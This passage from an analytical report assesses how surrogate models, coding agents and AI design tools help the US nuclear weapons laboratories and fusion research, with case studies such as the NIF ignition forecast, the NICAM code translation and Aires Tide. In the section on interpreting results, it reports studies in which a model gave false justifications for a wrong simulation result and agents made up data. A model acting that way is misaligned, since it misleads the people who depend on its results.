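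The networks built by Perez's team at Los Alamos could give erratic results for arrangements of atoms unlike those in the training data. The team therefore developed a way to find and fill these gaps in the data automatically with deliberately varied arrangements, including ones that experts would have had trouble foreseeing. Los Alamos reports that the resulting models stay accurate even in extreme conditions.

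### The forecast of the 2022 fusion shot

The best public test of these methods comes from the National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore, where 192 laser beams compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen until some of it fuses. Although the facility supports stockpile stewardship as well as fusion energy research, Livermore has published both the forecast and the result. On 5 December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy and the fusion reactions released 3.15. This was the first such experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered, which is the definition of ignition used here.

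A few days earlier, a team at the laboratory had told its leaders that ignition was slightly more likely than not. After a record shot in August 2021, Livermore had repeated the experiment with the same design and got widely varying results, because no two capsules or laser pulses are exactly alike. A simulation of the design as drawn could not predict this variation, so the team wanted a range of likely results, with a probability for each.

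*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team trained a surrogate on about 30,000 simulations with different imperfections. For each past shot, they then worked backwards from the measurements to find the imperfections that would best explain them. This took about a million evaluations, far too many for the simulation itself. Using the surrogate cut the number of full runs by a factor of about 33. The team combined the results for the 2021 shot and its repeats into what Kelli Humbird, a physicist on the team, called "a distribution of things that go wrong".

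The December design was new, so the old surrogate did not fit it. The team had perhaps two weeks to make a forecast, too little time for another 30,000 simulations. They ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used them to adjust the existing surrogate, a technique called transfer learning. They then applied the usual imperfections to the new design and counted how often the predicted energy exceeded the energy of the lasers.

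Published accounts give three different probabilities for the result. Kustowski and colleagues report 48 per cent. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2 per cent and says that the leaders saw a figure just over 50. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, which covers the team's August 2025 study in *Science*, gives 74 per cent. According to Gizmodo, later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from about 50 to 70 per cent. The 74 per cent therefore appears to come from a model that the team revised after the shot, and the forecast made before the shot was close to 50 per cent.

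Livermore's model gave the December shot a 50.2 per cent chance of ignition, so the shot's success is only weak evidence for the model. If a rival model had given the shot 17.3 per cent, the chance that Livermore's article gives for the 2021 design, ignition would favour Livermore's model by a factor of about three (50.2 ÷ 17.3). That is some support, but a single lucky result could easily produce it.

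Forecasting the energy yield was a harder test. The team expected two to three times the 2021 record of 1.35 megajoules, and the result was 2.3 times. It also fell within the model's 50 per cent probability range, though towards the upper end. But Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". In November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues reported that later shots at the same laser energy had agreed with the predictions. Such evidence builds up slowly because the facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year.

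These probabilities may be imprecise. Kustowski and colleagues give the older design a 7 per cent chance of ignition, while Livermore's article gives it 17.3 per cent. The gap suggests that the estimated probability of an unlikely result depends heavily on choices within the model, even when the model is broadly right about which design is better.

Livermore's physicists, led by Annie Kritcher, worked out the changes for the December design using conventional simulations and their own judgement. The AI team then estimated how well the design would cope with real imperfections. Livermore has since given AI a larger role. *Harnessing exascale and machine learning to advance fusion energy science* (Humbird, 2025) describes IceCap, a project that searches for designs that release a lot of energy and still work when something goes slightly wrong. It combines the El Capitan supercomputer, a neural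 network that replaces the slow atomic physics calculations, and the team's models of shot-to-shot variation.

Livermore says it is applying the same general approach to stockpile stewardship, but its article on the forecast gives results only for drug research, not for warheads. The fusion case is also easier in one important respect, because the team could learn from several recent repeats of one experiment, while weapon designers have no comparable series of recent full-scale tests.

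### How surrogates go wrong

A network trained on the density of water between 10 and 90 degrees Celsius will predict the density at 50 degrees very well. At 110 degrees and ordinary pressure, it will probably extend the gentle curve it has fitted and give the density of a hot liquid, because its training data contained no examples of boiling. Water at that temperature and pressure is steam, which is more than a thousand times less dense.

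This extrapolation is the main danger when engineers use a surrogate to look for something new. Lewis and colleagues call it a "high risk" and note that fusion experiments have performance cliffs, where a small change in the inputs causes a large change in the result. If a cliff lies outside the training data, or between two widely spaced examples, the surrogate may miss it and engineers may not notice the error.

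Weapons codes had a similar weakness long before AI. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), the review of NNSA's computing needs, notes that early simulations had "little predictive capability outside a narrow envelope" set by the test data. Modern codes do better because they contain more of the physics, and equations such as conservation of energy hold even in untested conditions. An ordinary surrogate loses that advantage because it reproduces the equations' results only in conditions covered by its training data.

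A surrogate that copies a simulation perfectly also copies its errors. Humbird told Gizmodo that programmers often simplify fusion codes so that computers can finish the calculation, and that the simulations can introduce errors of their own. If, for example, a simulation overestimates the real quantity by 15 per cent and a surrogate stays within 2 per cent of the simulation, the surrogate's true error could be about 17 per cent. The engineers' tests on held-back examples would show an error of only 2 per cent, because those examples come from the same simulation.

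Livermore corrects the network by retraining part of it on experimental data. The physicist Brian Spears explains in an article by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) that the network first learns the theory from simulations and then makes "accurate corrections to what we actually see in the experiments". A small number of experiments can then correct a model trained on many thousands of simulations. The corrections are best supported under conditions close to those of the experiments and become guesses further away.

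A surrogate also keeps the assumptions of the simulation it was trained on. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a surrogate for a cylindrical experiment. Researchers have to retrain it to study a spherical experiment or to drop a simplifying assumption about the magnetic field. With a conventional code, they may only need to change a setting or replace one module.

Error bars can also give false confidence. Twenty networks trained on the same examples may all continue the water curve past boiling point in the same way, so they would agree closely and all be wrong. Testing the error bars on held-back examples does not solve this, because those examples lie in the same range as the training data.

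Screening adds another source of error. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 options in the earlier example are good, and that the surrogate classifies 99 per cent of both good and bad options correctly. It will find 99 of the good ones, but it will also approve 999 bad ones. Only 9 per cent of the options on its shortlist will be good, even though the surrogate is 99 per cent accurate.

The final check with the full simulation deals with this problem. Running all 1,098 shortlisted options takes about 11,000 hours, so the whole exercise still takes about a ninth of the time needed to simulate everything. The check cannot recover the good option that the surrogate rejected, and the engineers need an experiment to reveal an error in the simulation itself.

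### Checking a model that has no equations

Engineers could manage most of these failures if they could predict where a surrogate will be reliable. The National Academies' 2023 committee judged that predicting this was still an unsolved mathematical problem, especially for systems in which several kinds of physics interact. It warned that without rigorous checking the usefulness of AI methods would be "severely limited". It expected AI to complement physics-based simulation, which would remain at the core of NNSA's work.

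Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) concluded that these models have no equivalent of the established methods for verifying and validating simulations and estimating their uncertainty, and that those methods do not transfer directly to them.

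Neural networks are harder to verify than conventional codes, for which mathematicians can calculate how fast the error should shrink as the grid gets finer. More training data usually improves a network, but nobody can calculate by how much, or be sure that it will help in the case that matters. Training also starts from random values, so two networks with the same design and data can give different answers. The committee adds that results can change with the computer and software used, and that commercial developers may not let a laboratory inspect their models.

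The committee also found that the ability of these models to extrapolate to new physical conditions remains "largely aspirational". Models can perform worse even when researchers change only the grid on which the data are stored. The committee warned that a narrow range of predictions may hide the risk of failure.

These findings apply less strongly to a small surrogate for a single simulation, because its developers know exactly what data they used and can check any answer by running the original code. The committee therefore considered surrogate modelling suitable for near-term use, along with exploratory research and advice to human experts. It wanted new standards before anyone relied on foundation models to control equipment, protect it or support a licence. Ahrens and colleagues had taken a similar position on weapons work in 2023. They wrote that, until the problems of trust are solved,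 high-consequence decisions require either that AI keep to validated solutions or that a person stay involved.

In the committee's view, a model that fails validation in some conditions can still be useful in others. A laboratory might use it only in the range where the evidence is good, or have staff record its predictions without acting on them until it is shown to be reliable. The National Academies also favour hybrids, which use a conventional solver to apply the physical laws and a neural network to speed up the calculation. The fusion surrogates that replace one slow calculation inside a larger code are simple hybrids.

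All of these arrangements still need measurements. The committee concluded that AI will require "more and different physical experiments", because simulations alone cannot guarantee that a prediction is correct. A weapons laboratory that uses surrogates to explore thousands of unfamiliar options may save a great deal of computing time but have no experiment close enough to the best option to show whether it would work.

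## What can language models and AI agents do for simulation codes?

Language models and AI agents can write new simulation codes, adapt old ones to new machines, prepare and launch runs, and interpret the results. They differ in this from surrogate models, which replace a simulation code. The public evidence comes mostly from climate, fusion, reactor and materials research, where scientists can publish their code and report their mistakes.

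By late 2026, agents in these fields did well at tasks where people could check the result against a trusted answer, such as translating an existing program. They were much less reliable at writing new simulations that people had nothing to check against.

### Writing new code

On 1 May 2025, the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave fourteen teams a day to try ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on nuclear energy problems. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models were most useful for planning. One team used them to turn its brainstorming notes into a concept paper on fusion reactor control within a few hours. Another used them to produce a complete experimental programme with a budget, although the programme lacked technical detail.

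The teams that wanted to automate simulations had less success. One was studying how to raise the power of an existing type of reactor, which requires separate codes for neutrons, heat, fuel and structure. ChatGPT produced a sensible plan for linking the codes, but the input files it wrote for some of them were "very far from functional", even after the team supplied user manuals and simple examples. A second team wanted a surrogate for a slow code that tracks particles. It got a sound outline but found no public data for training the surrogate. None of the fourteen teams ended the day with production-ready code.

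Almeldein and colleagues attribute much of this to limited access. Many reactor codes are under export control, so a public model has probably seen few examples of their input files. It has probably seen even fewer for weapons codes.

A team predicting damage in ageing concrete reported a score of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit. The score shows only that the model fitted synthetic data, which may not resemble real concrete. ChatGPT had written the code, and the team did not evaluate the accuracy of the results.

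Later models write simulation files that often run, but a file that runs can still simulate the wrong problem. Suppose an engineer wants to calculate how a hot metal rod cools. If the ends are insulated, heat can't escape through them, but if they touch ice, it drains away quickly. A single line in the file may determine which case the computer solves. If that line is wrong, the file still runs and produces a smooth temperature curve, but for a rod whose ends are under different conditions from the engineer's.

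Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 220 plain-language requests for simulations in MOOSE, an open-source engineering platform, and had an expert version of each to compare with. A MOOSE file lists the terms of its equations one by one, so the team could build a checker that reads the equations from the file and compares them with the expert's. These are the results for five models:

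| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Share of those with a confirmed error | Files that ran and passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 41% | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 59% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 60% | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 68% | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 30% | 75 |

(The checker could not settle the remaining files. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra also had to write out the specification before the code, so their rows are not strictly comparable with the others.)

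Most of the errors changed the answer. When the team solved a subset of the problems, 56 of 63 files with a confirmed error gave results that were off by more than 1 per cent, compared with 6 of 48 files that had passed. The median error among the faulty files was almost twice the size of the correct solution.

These figures reflect one attempt per model, and the OpenAI models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. An agent that can test and revise its work should do better, but it needs to check that the file describes the right rod. If it only edits until the error messages stop, it may miss that kind of mistake.

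Song and colleagues tried giving the checker's report back to the models. When the checker used the expert's specification, the report helped all four models they tested more than asking the model to check its own work. When the checker used the model's own reading of the request, the report made some models worse, so someone still has to state the physics correctly. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, sometimes misread the request but wrote correct code, then changed the code to match the misreading after the checker warned of the mismatch.

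### Moving old code

Simulation codes often outlive the computers they were written for. Many are in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s. The newest supercomputers get most of their speed from graphics processors, which older programs can't use without changes. Rewriting a large code by hand can take years of skilled work, and a small mistake can alter the simulated physics.

In 2025, agents could translate small pieces of code. *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (2025) describes a group of agents that translated several such pieces, including one from a working climate model. By October 2026, an agent had translated most of a climate model. In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026), Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the Japanese model NICAM from Fortran to C++, a language better suited to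 the new machines. The agent worked through about 140,000 lines of Fortran and wrote all 35,000 lines of the new version, which is shorter partly because the team left out options it didn't need. On the same processor, a test run took 81 seconds with the Fortran version and 47 with the new one.

The researchers set the goals, approved a plan and reviewed each module as the agent finished it. Unlike people writing new code, they had an old program that could supply the right answers. They recorded the inputs and outputs of each Fortran routine, ran the new routine on the same inputs, and normally required the outputs to agree to about one part in ten trillion.

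Next they ran the assembled model for 30 or 60 time steps and compared its energy and mass with the original's. This revealed that the infrared radiation reaching the ground was consistently wrong, even though every routine had passed its own test. Those tests had taken the surface temperature from the old model's records, but the full program had to calculate it at the start, and the agent had left out that step.

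Longer runs needed a different test because weather is chaotic. A rounding difference in the fifteenth decimal place grows until two correct programs forecast different storms. The team therefore ran each version 100 times for ten simulated days, with minute changes to the starting temperatures, and compared the statistics. For each of 59 quantities, they scored every new run as

*z = (value in the new run − average of the old runs) / standard deviation of the old runs*

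A score of 2 means that the run was two standard deviations from the old model's average. In both versions, 95.3 per cent of the scores fell between −2 and 2, so the new model varied in much the same way as the old one. This is good evidence that the two versions behave alike for those quantities over ten days, but it is weak evidence about conditions the runs did not reach.

The AI use cost about $5,600 at list prices. The agent was active on 23 days and received 797 instructions. Ren and colleagues did not record their own working hours, and nobody translated the model by hand for comparison, so the time saved is unknown. They say that the agent produced code faster than they could inspect it. Human review and their subscription's usage limits were the main constraints on progress. They also cite similar translations of an ocean model and a plasma code, both under expert supervision.

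Agents could probably help an established weapons laboratory most directly by translating its old codes, since it has decades of results to test the new versions against. A newcomer without a trusted code has nothing to translate. Even a perfect translation keeps the errors of the original code, as a perfect surrogate does.

### Preparing and launching runs

A study of forty designs requires forty sets of input files, forty supercomputer jobs and forty outputs to compare. Staff at Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos have built the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA), a system of AI agents for this work, and have published its results for fusion research.

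*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. A planning agent takes instructions in ordinary English and passes work to four others. One edits the input files, one submits and monitors the jobs, one decides which designs to try next, and one trains and runs a surrogate model. The team gave each agent a limited set of tools because it found this more reliable than letting agents write and run arbitrary code.

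A scientist can ask MADA for one simulation and look at the result, or set a goal and let the agents work towards it. In the published test of the second approach, the design agent studied images from a surrogate trained on 3,000 simulations, proposed a batch of designs, and repeated this nine times. Every design in the last batch passed the surrogate's threshold for fusion ignition, but no one tested the designs in an experiment. The test showed that the agents could run the search, though Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a traditional optimisation method would also have succeeded.

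The second paper, *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026), covers larger tests on Tuolumne, a supercomputer at Livermore. This version adds an agent that builds the mesh, the grid on which a code solves its equations. All the agents use general-purpose OpenAI models without extra training. Their specialist knowledge comes from written instructions, software manuals and the tools themselves.

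In one test, MADA examined 40 designs in about 40 minutes and improved the score it was optimising by 10 per cent. Nearly all of that time went on the simulations, which took about 20 minutes each and ran on the supercomputer in two batches of 20. The saving was in human labour. Menon and colleagues say a comparable study typically takes an expert days, but they did not time one, and an expert who could reuse scripts from an earlier study would presumably need less time. The 40 minutes also exclude connecting the agents to the laboratory's software, which the team calls the main upfront effort, though later studies can reuse the connections.

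A second test used 1,800 simulations. After 200 widely spread runs, the agents picked the two best designs, which used different combinations of settings. They proposed searching near each design, as most engineers would, and also trying each design with the other's settings. One of these swaps, using only 60 runs, gave the best result, about 11 per cent better than the best from a 1,000-run search near the leading design. An experienced designer might well have suggested the same swap, and the team did not run a rival method on this problem.

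They did make such a comparison on a simpler problem, using a surrogate model to evaluate the designs. They compared five agent-led searches with 100 runs of a standard optimiser. For one goal, all five searches found the best design in fewer than 40 attempts, while many of the standard runs got stuck on worse ones. For the opposite goal, all five settled on the same good design and missed the best one. Agreement among searches is therefore poor evidence that they have found the best design.

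People still choose the objective, variables and limits, and decide whether a result makes physical sense. In early trials, fully autonomous agents wasted computer time on badly planned runs. For the large test, the team required human approval before each follow-on study and found this more useful than full autonomy. The software also rejects invalid inputs with an error message so the agent can correct them and resubmit the job.

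An AI agent can choose a value that the simulation code accepts but that makes the results wrong. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of the time step in a simulation of moving atoms, where the user asks for 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). If the agent sets 1, the results are still sound. If it sets 10, the simulation crashes and the mistake is obvious. If it sets 3, the simulation finishes normally with corrupted results, and the only way to find the mistake is to read the script. The same instructions can also produce a flawless run one day and a silent failure the next, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability.

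### Interpreting results

After each round, MADA's design agent ranks the designs and explains what the good ones have in common. Menon and colleagues found that these explanations helped experts judge a proposed study before approving it. The Livermore laboratory (LLNL) also describes an AI "co-scientist" that examines unfamiliar scientific data and builds interactive displays of it, while people check the results.

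An explanation is less helpful to someone who can't judge it. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), a researcher with a degree in electrical engineering and no training in fluid flow or heat transfer used GPT and Claude models to simulate a furnace that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. When asked for the whole simulation at once, neither model produced one that reached a solution. The researcher then built it in six stages, with a numerical test for each, and eventually got a working simulation.

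Two mistakes show why a beginner may not notice a wrong result. In one version, the gas entered the furnace at 14.6 metres a second instead of 3.45. This error survived thirteen further prompts because the test for that stage checked the shape of the flow but not its speed. In another version, graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast, although the program ran without trouble, the mass balanced, and the coverage stayed between zero and 100 per cent. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude justified it with a real concept from chemical engineering, and it gave more elaborate versions of the same argument when questioned further. The researcher went through the code by hand and found that the actual causes included an upside-down density formula.

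Chiang and He call this kind of result a "false summit", because it looks like success to anyone who doesn't know enough to tell that it isn't. Giving the models the correct equations as explicit instructions cut the number of prompts in the last stage by 91 per cent for GPT and 64 per cent for Claude. But the models still gave false justifications in three of the four combinations of model and method, including both combinations that used these instructions.

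The study covers one researcher and one problem, and it can support either side of the argument about novices. The researcher was new to the field and still produced a working simulation, which is real uplift. But the researcher had chosen a well-documented process and could check the simulation against published reaction rates, hand calculations and conservation laws. Someone simulating a secret device would have far fewer outside facts to check against, and would be less likely to know which ones mattered.

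Agents working alone have a similar weakness. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce published physics research, found that they almost never traced a strange result to its cause. They usually accepted the output, where an expert would often suspect the code first, and in the worst cases they made up data.

### Is generative AI still only "a modest aid"?

The "modest" rating in the survey by Bajema and Zarka concerned mainly 3D modelling, so it is a poor guide to language models that write or run code.

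In May 2025, fourteen teams of specialists at Oak Ridge could not get production-ready code from the best public models. In the summer and autumn of 2026, three researchers used an agent to rebuild most of a climate model. The change is large, but only part of it is due to better models. The Oak Ridge teams had one day and worked mainly through chatbots, while the climate researchers had weeks, an agent that could run its own tests, and full access to a well-organised code. A weapons laboratory could provide the same conditions the climate researchers had, and Los Alamos already has OpenAI models on a classified network.

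For an organisation like that, "modest" now looks too low for translating codes and managing large sets of runs. It is still about right for someone who wants a new physics code and can't check the result, although the large difference between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra suggests this could change quickly.

The time an agent can save by writing code is limited by the work that remains, as with a surrogate for one slow part of a simulation. If review and testing take 40 of the 100 days needed to update a code, an agent that wrote the code instantly would make the project only two and a half times faster. To save more time, the laboratory would also have to speed up the checking, either with automatic tests as good as the reviewers or by accepting code that nobody has read closely.

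## What does AI add to three-dimensional modelling and the design of parts?

AI can speed up the design of a part by proposing shapes, preparing them for simulation and adapting them for a 3D printer. The best-documented example from the US weapons laboratories is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that NNSA announced in June 2026. NNSA said it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to produce than with traditional manufacturing, but gave no baseline for either figure, and 3D printing probably accounts for much of the saving.

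### From a goal to a printed part

Suppose an engineer needs a metal bracket to hold a pump on a wall. In the traditional method, the engineer draws a bracket, simulates the load, thickens the places where the stress is too high and tries again. With shape optimisation, the engineer states a goal and its limits instead:

*find the shape with the least mass, such that greatest stress ≤ allowed stress and the bracket fits the space*

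A program starts with a solid block divided into small cells. It simulates the load, thins out the cells that carry little of it, and repeats until it can remove no more material. The resulting part often looks like bone.

This method dates from the 1980s and doesn't need machine learning. AI can speed it up by replacing the slow stress simulation with a surrogate model, or can suggest a starting shape learned from earlier parts. An AI agent can also set up the runs from a plain-English request, as the Multi-Agent Design Assistant does for fusion. "AI-designed" can therefore mean that a model proposed the shape, or only that it ran a conventional optimiser.

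The finished shape meets only the requirements the engineer wrote down. If the engineer specifies the pump's weight but forgets that people will knock it sideways, the program removes the metal that would have resisted the knock.

The same approach works for whole vehicles. *Long-Range Mars Rotorcraft Design Optimization using Machine Learning* describes NASA work on a Mars helicopter, in which engineers combined surrogates with estimates of mass and balance. They ran 3,000 aircraft simulations in under six hours on 240 processor cores, or less than half a core-hour per aircraft. They can now search the designs that a pilot or autopilot could control for the one with the longest range or largest payload. Designers usually have to make such choices early, using much cruder calculations.

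Before engineers can simulate a shape, they have to turn the drawing into a mesh of small cells. Drawings often contain gaps between surfaces that a person wouldn't notice but that stop the meshing program. They also contain details, such as an engraved logo, that would need thousands of tiny cells but don't affect the answer. AI can learn from past examples which details to remove and where to put the smallest cells. It can also remove a detail that matters, such as the rounding of an inside corner. Rounding spreads the stress, and if the AI replaces it with a sharp corner, the calculated stress there keeps rising as the mesh gets finer.

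Printing has its own constraints. In one common method, a laser melts metal powder one thin layer at a time. Steep overhangs need temporary supports, hollow spaces need holes to let out the loose powder, and the metal warps as it cools. If a simulation predicts that an edge will curl upwards by 0.4 millimetres, software can lower that edge in the file by the same amount so that the part comes out straight. A surrogate makes it practical to test many positions and corrections before printing anything.

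AI can also help check the part while the machine is making it. LLNL has developed a camera system that uses machine learning to measure each layer in a different kind of printer, one that lays down filaments of material. Its engineers tried the system on a full-size component too large for a conventional CT scanner. The cameras check only geometry, so a part could pass and still have a weakness in the material.

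### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a cone about 11 feet tall that carries instruments to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore developed it with the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes non-nuclear parts for warheads. It was the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and AI tools.

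According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team used AI to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure and to decide where to put sensors and power connections. The team also used AI to help make the structure withstand heat and stress. Livermore contributed AI for arranging the payload.

Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explains in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the engineers connected an AI model to their existing simulation tools. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Turner says, presumably not literally, that setting up such studies could otherwise take 99 per cent of an engineer's time.

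The AI was a commercial model running on classified computers. SIGNAL Media calls it "OpenAI Version 3", which probably means o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. If so, the project shows what a general-purpose model with good tools could do more than a year ago, and newer models should do better. The team used two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, and calculated the heat flow and vibration on El Capitan.

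The team printed a first prototype in carbon fibre composite in January 2026, then smaller versions, and finally the full-size vehicle in a heat-resistant nickel alloy. In May, the team carried out two drops from 32,000 feet at Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah. NNSA (2026) calls both tests successful and says that the team dropped "the vehicle". The other accounts say that a balloon carried up two smaller versions and that the team recovered one of them. Sandia National Laboratories describes the version dropped on 19 May as half-scale. None of these accounts mentions a flight by the full-size vehicle, which went on display in Washington in June.

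The drops could not reproduce the heat of a weapon's flight. Even without air resistance, an object that falls from 32,000 feet, or about 9,750 metres, reaches only

*√(2 × 9.81 × 9,750) ≈ 440 metres per second*

A warhead from a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7 kilometres per second, with about 250 times as much energy per kilogram. The drops gave the team data on shock, vibration and stability, but its predictions about re-entry heating still rest mainly on simulation. For the W93, the first new US nuclear weapon under development in nearly 30 years, Sandia gathered re-entry vibration data with a sounding rocket, a research rocket that flies high and falls back. *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* (Vigil, 2026) reports that engineers can use the results to design the weapon's non-nuclear components.

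### How much cheaper and faster?

According to Sandia National Laboratories' fuller account of the time saved, researchers "designed, built and tested multiple vehicles" between October 2025 and March 2026, a process that normally takes about two years. Two years is 4.8 times as long as five months, which supports "nearly five times faster". The project would have been seven times faster only if the old process took 35 months.

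Even the factor of five may be too high. The balloon drops came in May, after the five months had ended. The dates in an article in Aerospace Testing International, a trade magazine, contradict its claim that the engineers had "designed, built and flight-tested" the vehicle in five months. The period from early October to the drop on 19 May was about seven and a half months. If the usual two years includes a flight test, the project was only about three times faster.

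NNSA's factor of seven is relative to "traditional manufacturing", so it may cover only the time needed to make the vehicle. If so, it would be consistent with a fivefold gain over the whole project.

The cost figure has the same problem. NNSA says the laboratories developed the product 15 times more cheaply. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, applies the same figure to "producing these vehicles", which suggests she means the cost of making each one. Neither organisation gives an amount in dollars or says whether the lower cost includes the engineers' salaries, the supercomputer time or the printing facility that opened in February. A comparison of production costs alone would leave out most of the design work, where AI contributed most.

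Turner told SIGNAL Media that the laboratories have data from earlier projects and can compare cost and time. The claims may rest on proper records, but outsiders cannot check them until the laboratories publish those records. A useful baseline would be a vehicle of similar size, with similar instruments and tested to the same standard, but the trade press has not supplied one. *How AI and 3D Printing Fast-Tracked the NNSA's Aires Tide Prototype* (Steiner, 2026) repeats the official figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

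### AI's share of the saving

Aires Tide combined at least three changes: AI in design, 3D printing in manufacture, and a project with fewer demands than a normal weapons programme. The published figures cover all of them together. An invented example shows why that makes AI's share impossible to calculate. Suppose a vehicle used to take 24 months:

| Method | Design | Manufacture | Testing | Total | Speed-up |
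|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months | 24 months | – |
| AI only | 2 months | 12 months | 4 months | 18 months | 1.3 times |
| Printing only | 8 months | 1 month | 4 months | 13 months | 1.8 times |
| AI and printing | 2 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months | 3.4 times |

Here AI saves 6 months and printing saves 11. If design had originally taken 12 months and manufacture 8, the project would still have gone from 24 months to 7, but AI would have saved 10 months and printing 7. The two totals alone therefore don't show how much time each change saved.

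Printing appears to have played a large role, based on the available details. The machine printed the fuselage as seven pieces nested inside one another, all at once, in less than six days. Sandia National Laboratories says that this significantly reduced time and cost compared with printing them one by one. Turner also credits the manufacturing method for much of the saving, saying that with standard manufacturing "it would take us forever".

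AI most clearly helped by reducing the labour of setting up and comparing simulations. Argonne National Laboratory, which is applying AI to civil nuclear engineering under the same Genesis initiative, reports cutting the time for engineering analysis from days to hours. That is a large gain on one task, but the remaining work limits the overall saving, as it does with surrogates and coding agents.

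Some of the benefit comes from combining AI with printing. An optimiser may generate a branching internal structure that a workshop couldn't cut from solid metal, so the design is useful only if a printer can make it. Printing also offers little advantage for a shape designed for ordinary machine tools. To separate the effects, the laboratories would have to make comparable vehicles by all four methods in the table, which would be expensive for a demonstration.

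Aires Tide was a concept demonstrator not meant for production, so the team presumably didn't have to show that a factory could make hundreds of identical copies or that each would work after decades in storage. It was also a flagship project with access to some of the world's fastest computers. Even so, sharing design files between sites was difficult, according to Turner, and AI did not remove that problem.

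Private companies have also developed vehicles quickly. Polygon Journal's *U.S. Firms test Venom Autonomous Strike Aircraft* reports that Divergent Technologies and Mach Industries announced that they had made a prototype aircraft ready to fly in 71 days. The aircraft had a different purpose, and the figure is the companies' own, but it casts doubt on Turner's claim that the laboratories moved faster than industry. It also suggests that digital manufacturing and a simple, modular design can save much time without a national laboratory's supercomputers.

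### Ordinary parts and sensitive ones

Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, compared Aires Tide to the Manhattan Project in an interview for Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026). The comparison is misleading because Aires Tide is not a warhead and contains no nuclear design, whereas the Manhattan Project produced fissile material and working bombs. The success of Aires Tide is evidence about structures, sensors and heat protection, which aerospace companies also work on.

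Williams (2026) was more careful a few months later in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. He argues that the method matters more than the vehicle and could help develop future systems at a fraction of the usual time and cost, but he accepts that thermonuclear warheads take years to develop and expects no "silver bullet". He also says the United States increasingly uses 3D printing to make components for its stockpile, so the method has uses beyond demonstrations.

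If NNSA's figures are even roughly right, the experts Bajema and Zarka surveyed were too cautious in expecting only incremental gains from 3D printing for this kind of part. Aires Tide does not test their doubts about the most sensitive items, such as plutonium components. Aerospace engineers have printed nickel alloys for years, and many organisations can publish what they learn. Far fewer people can work with plutonium, and much of what they know is secret, so there is less data for training a model.

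The laboratories also have to justify every departure from a warhead's tested design, which they do not have to do for a demonstrator. The best replacement part for an existing warhead may therefore be the one that differs least from the original, even if an optimiser can produce a lighter or cheaper one.

Engineers have installed AI-designed hardware from Argonne's project in a working test reactor, so in that respect the project has gone further than a demonstration. AI-designed parts can therefore meet the requirements of at least some nuclear facilities. Engineers can watch a reactor part in use and replace it if it performs badly, but they can't observe a warhead component doing its job in a nuclear explosion.

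Most military 3D printing still produces parts rather than complete weapons, according to *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (2026), a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, likewise worries less about access to nuclear weapons technology itself than about better delivery systems, such as ballistic missiles, and machinery for enriching uranium. Aires Tide is much closer to delivery systems than to warhead design, since a vehicle built to survive the flight to a target poses many of the same engineering problems as the part of a missile that carries the warhead.

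## How do data quality and secrecy limit what AI can do?

Good data on nuclear weapons is scarce even inside the weapons laboratories, because there have been few full-scale tests and simulations can't completely replace them. Secrecy also limits who can use the data. Outsiders have plenty of public science but few reliable details about weapons, and a public language model may fill the gaps with plausible errors.

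Secrecy also gives an advantage to states with test records, because they can train AI on data that states without access cannot use. But gathering the records in digital form makes them more valuable to a thief.

### Measurements, simulations and documents

The specialists Bajema and Zarka surveyed expected predictive AI to help only where good data was available. For weapons work, that data comes in three main forms.

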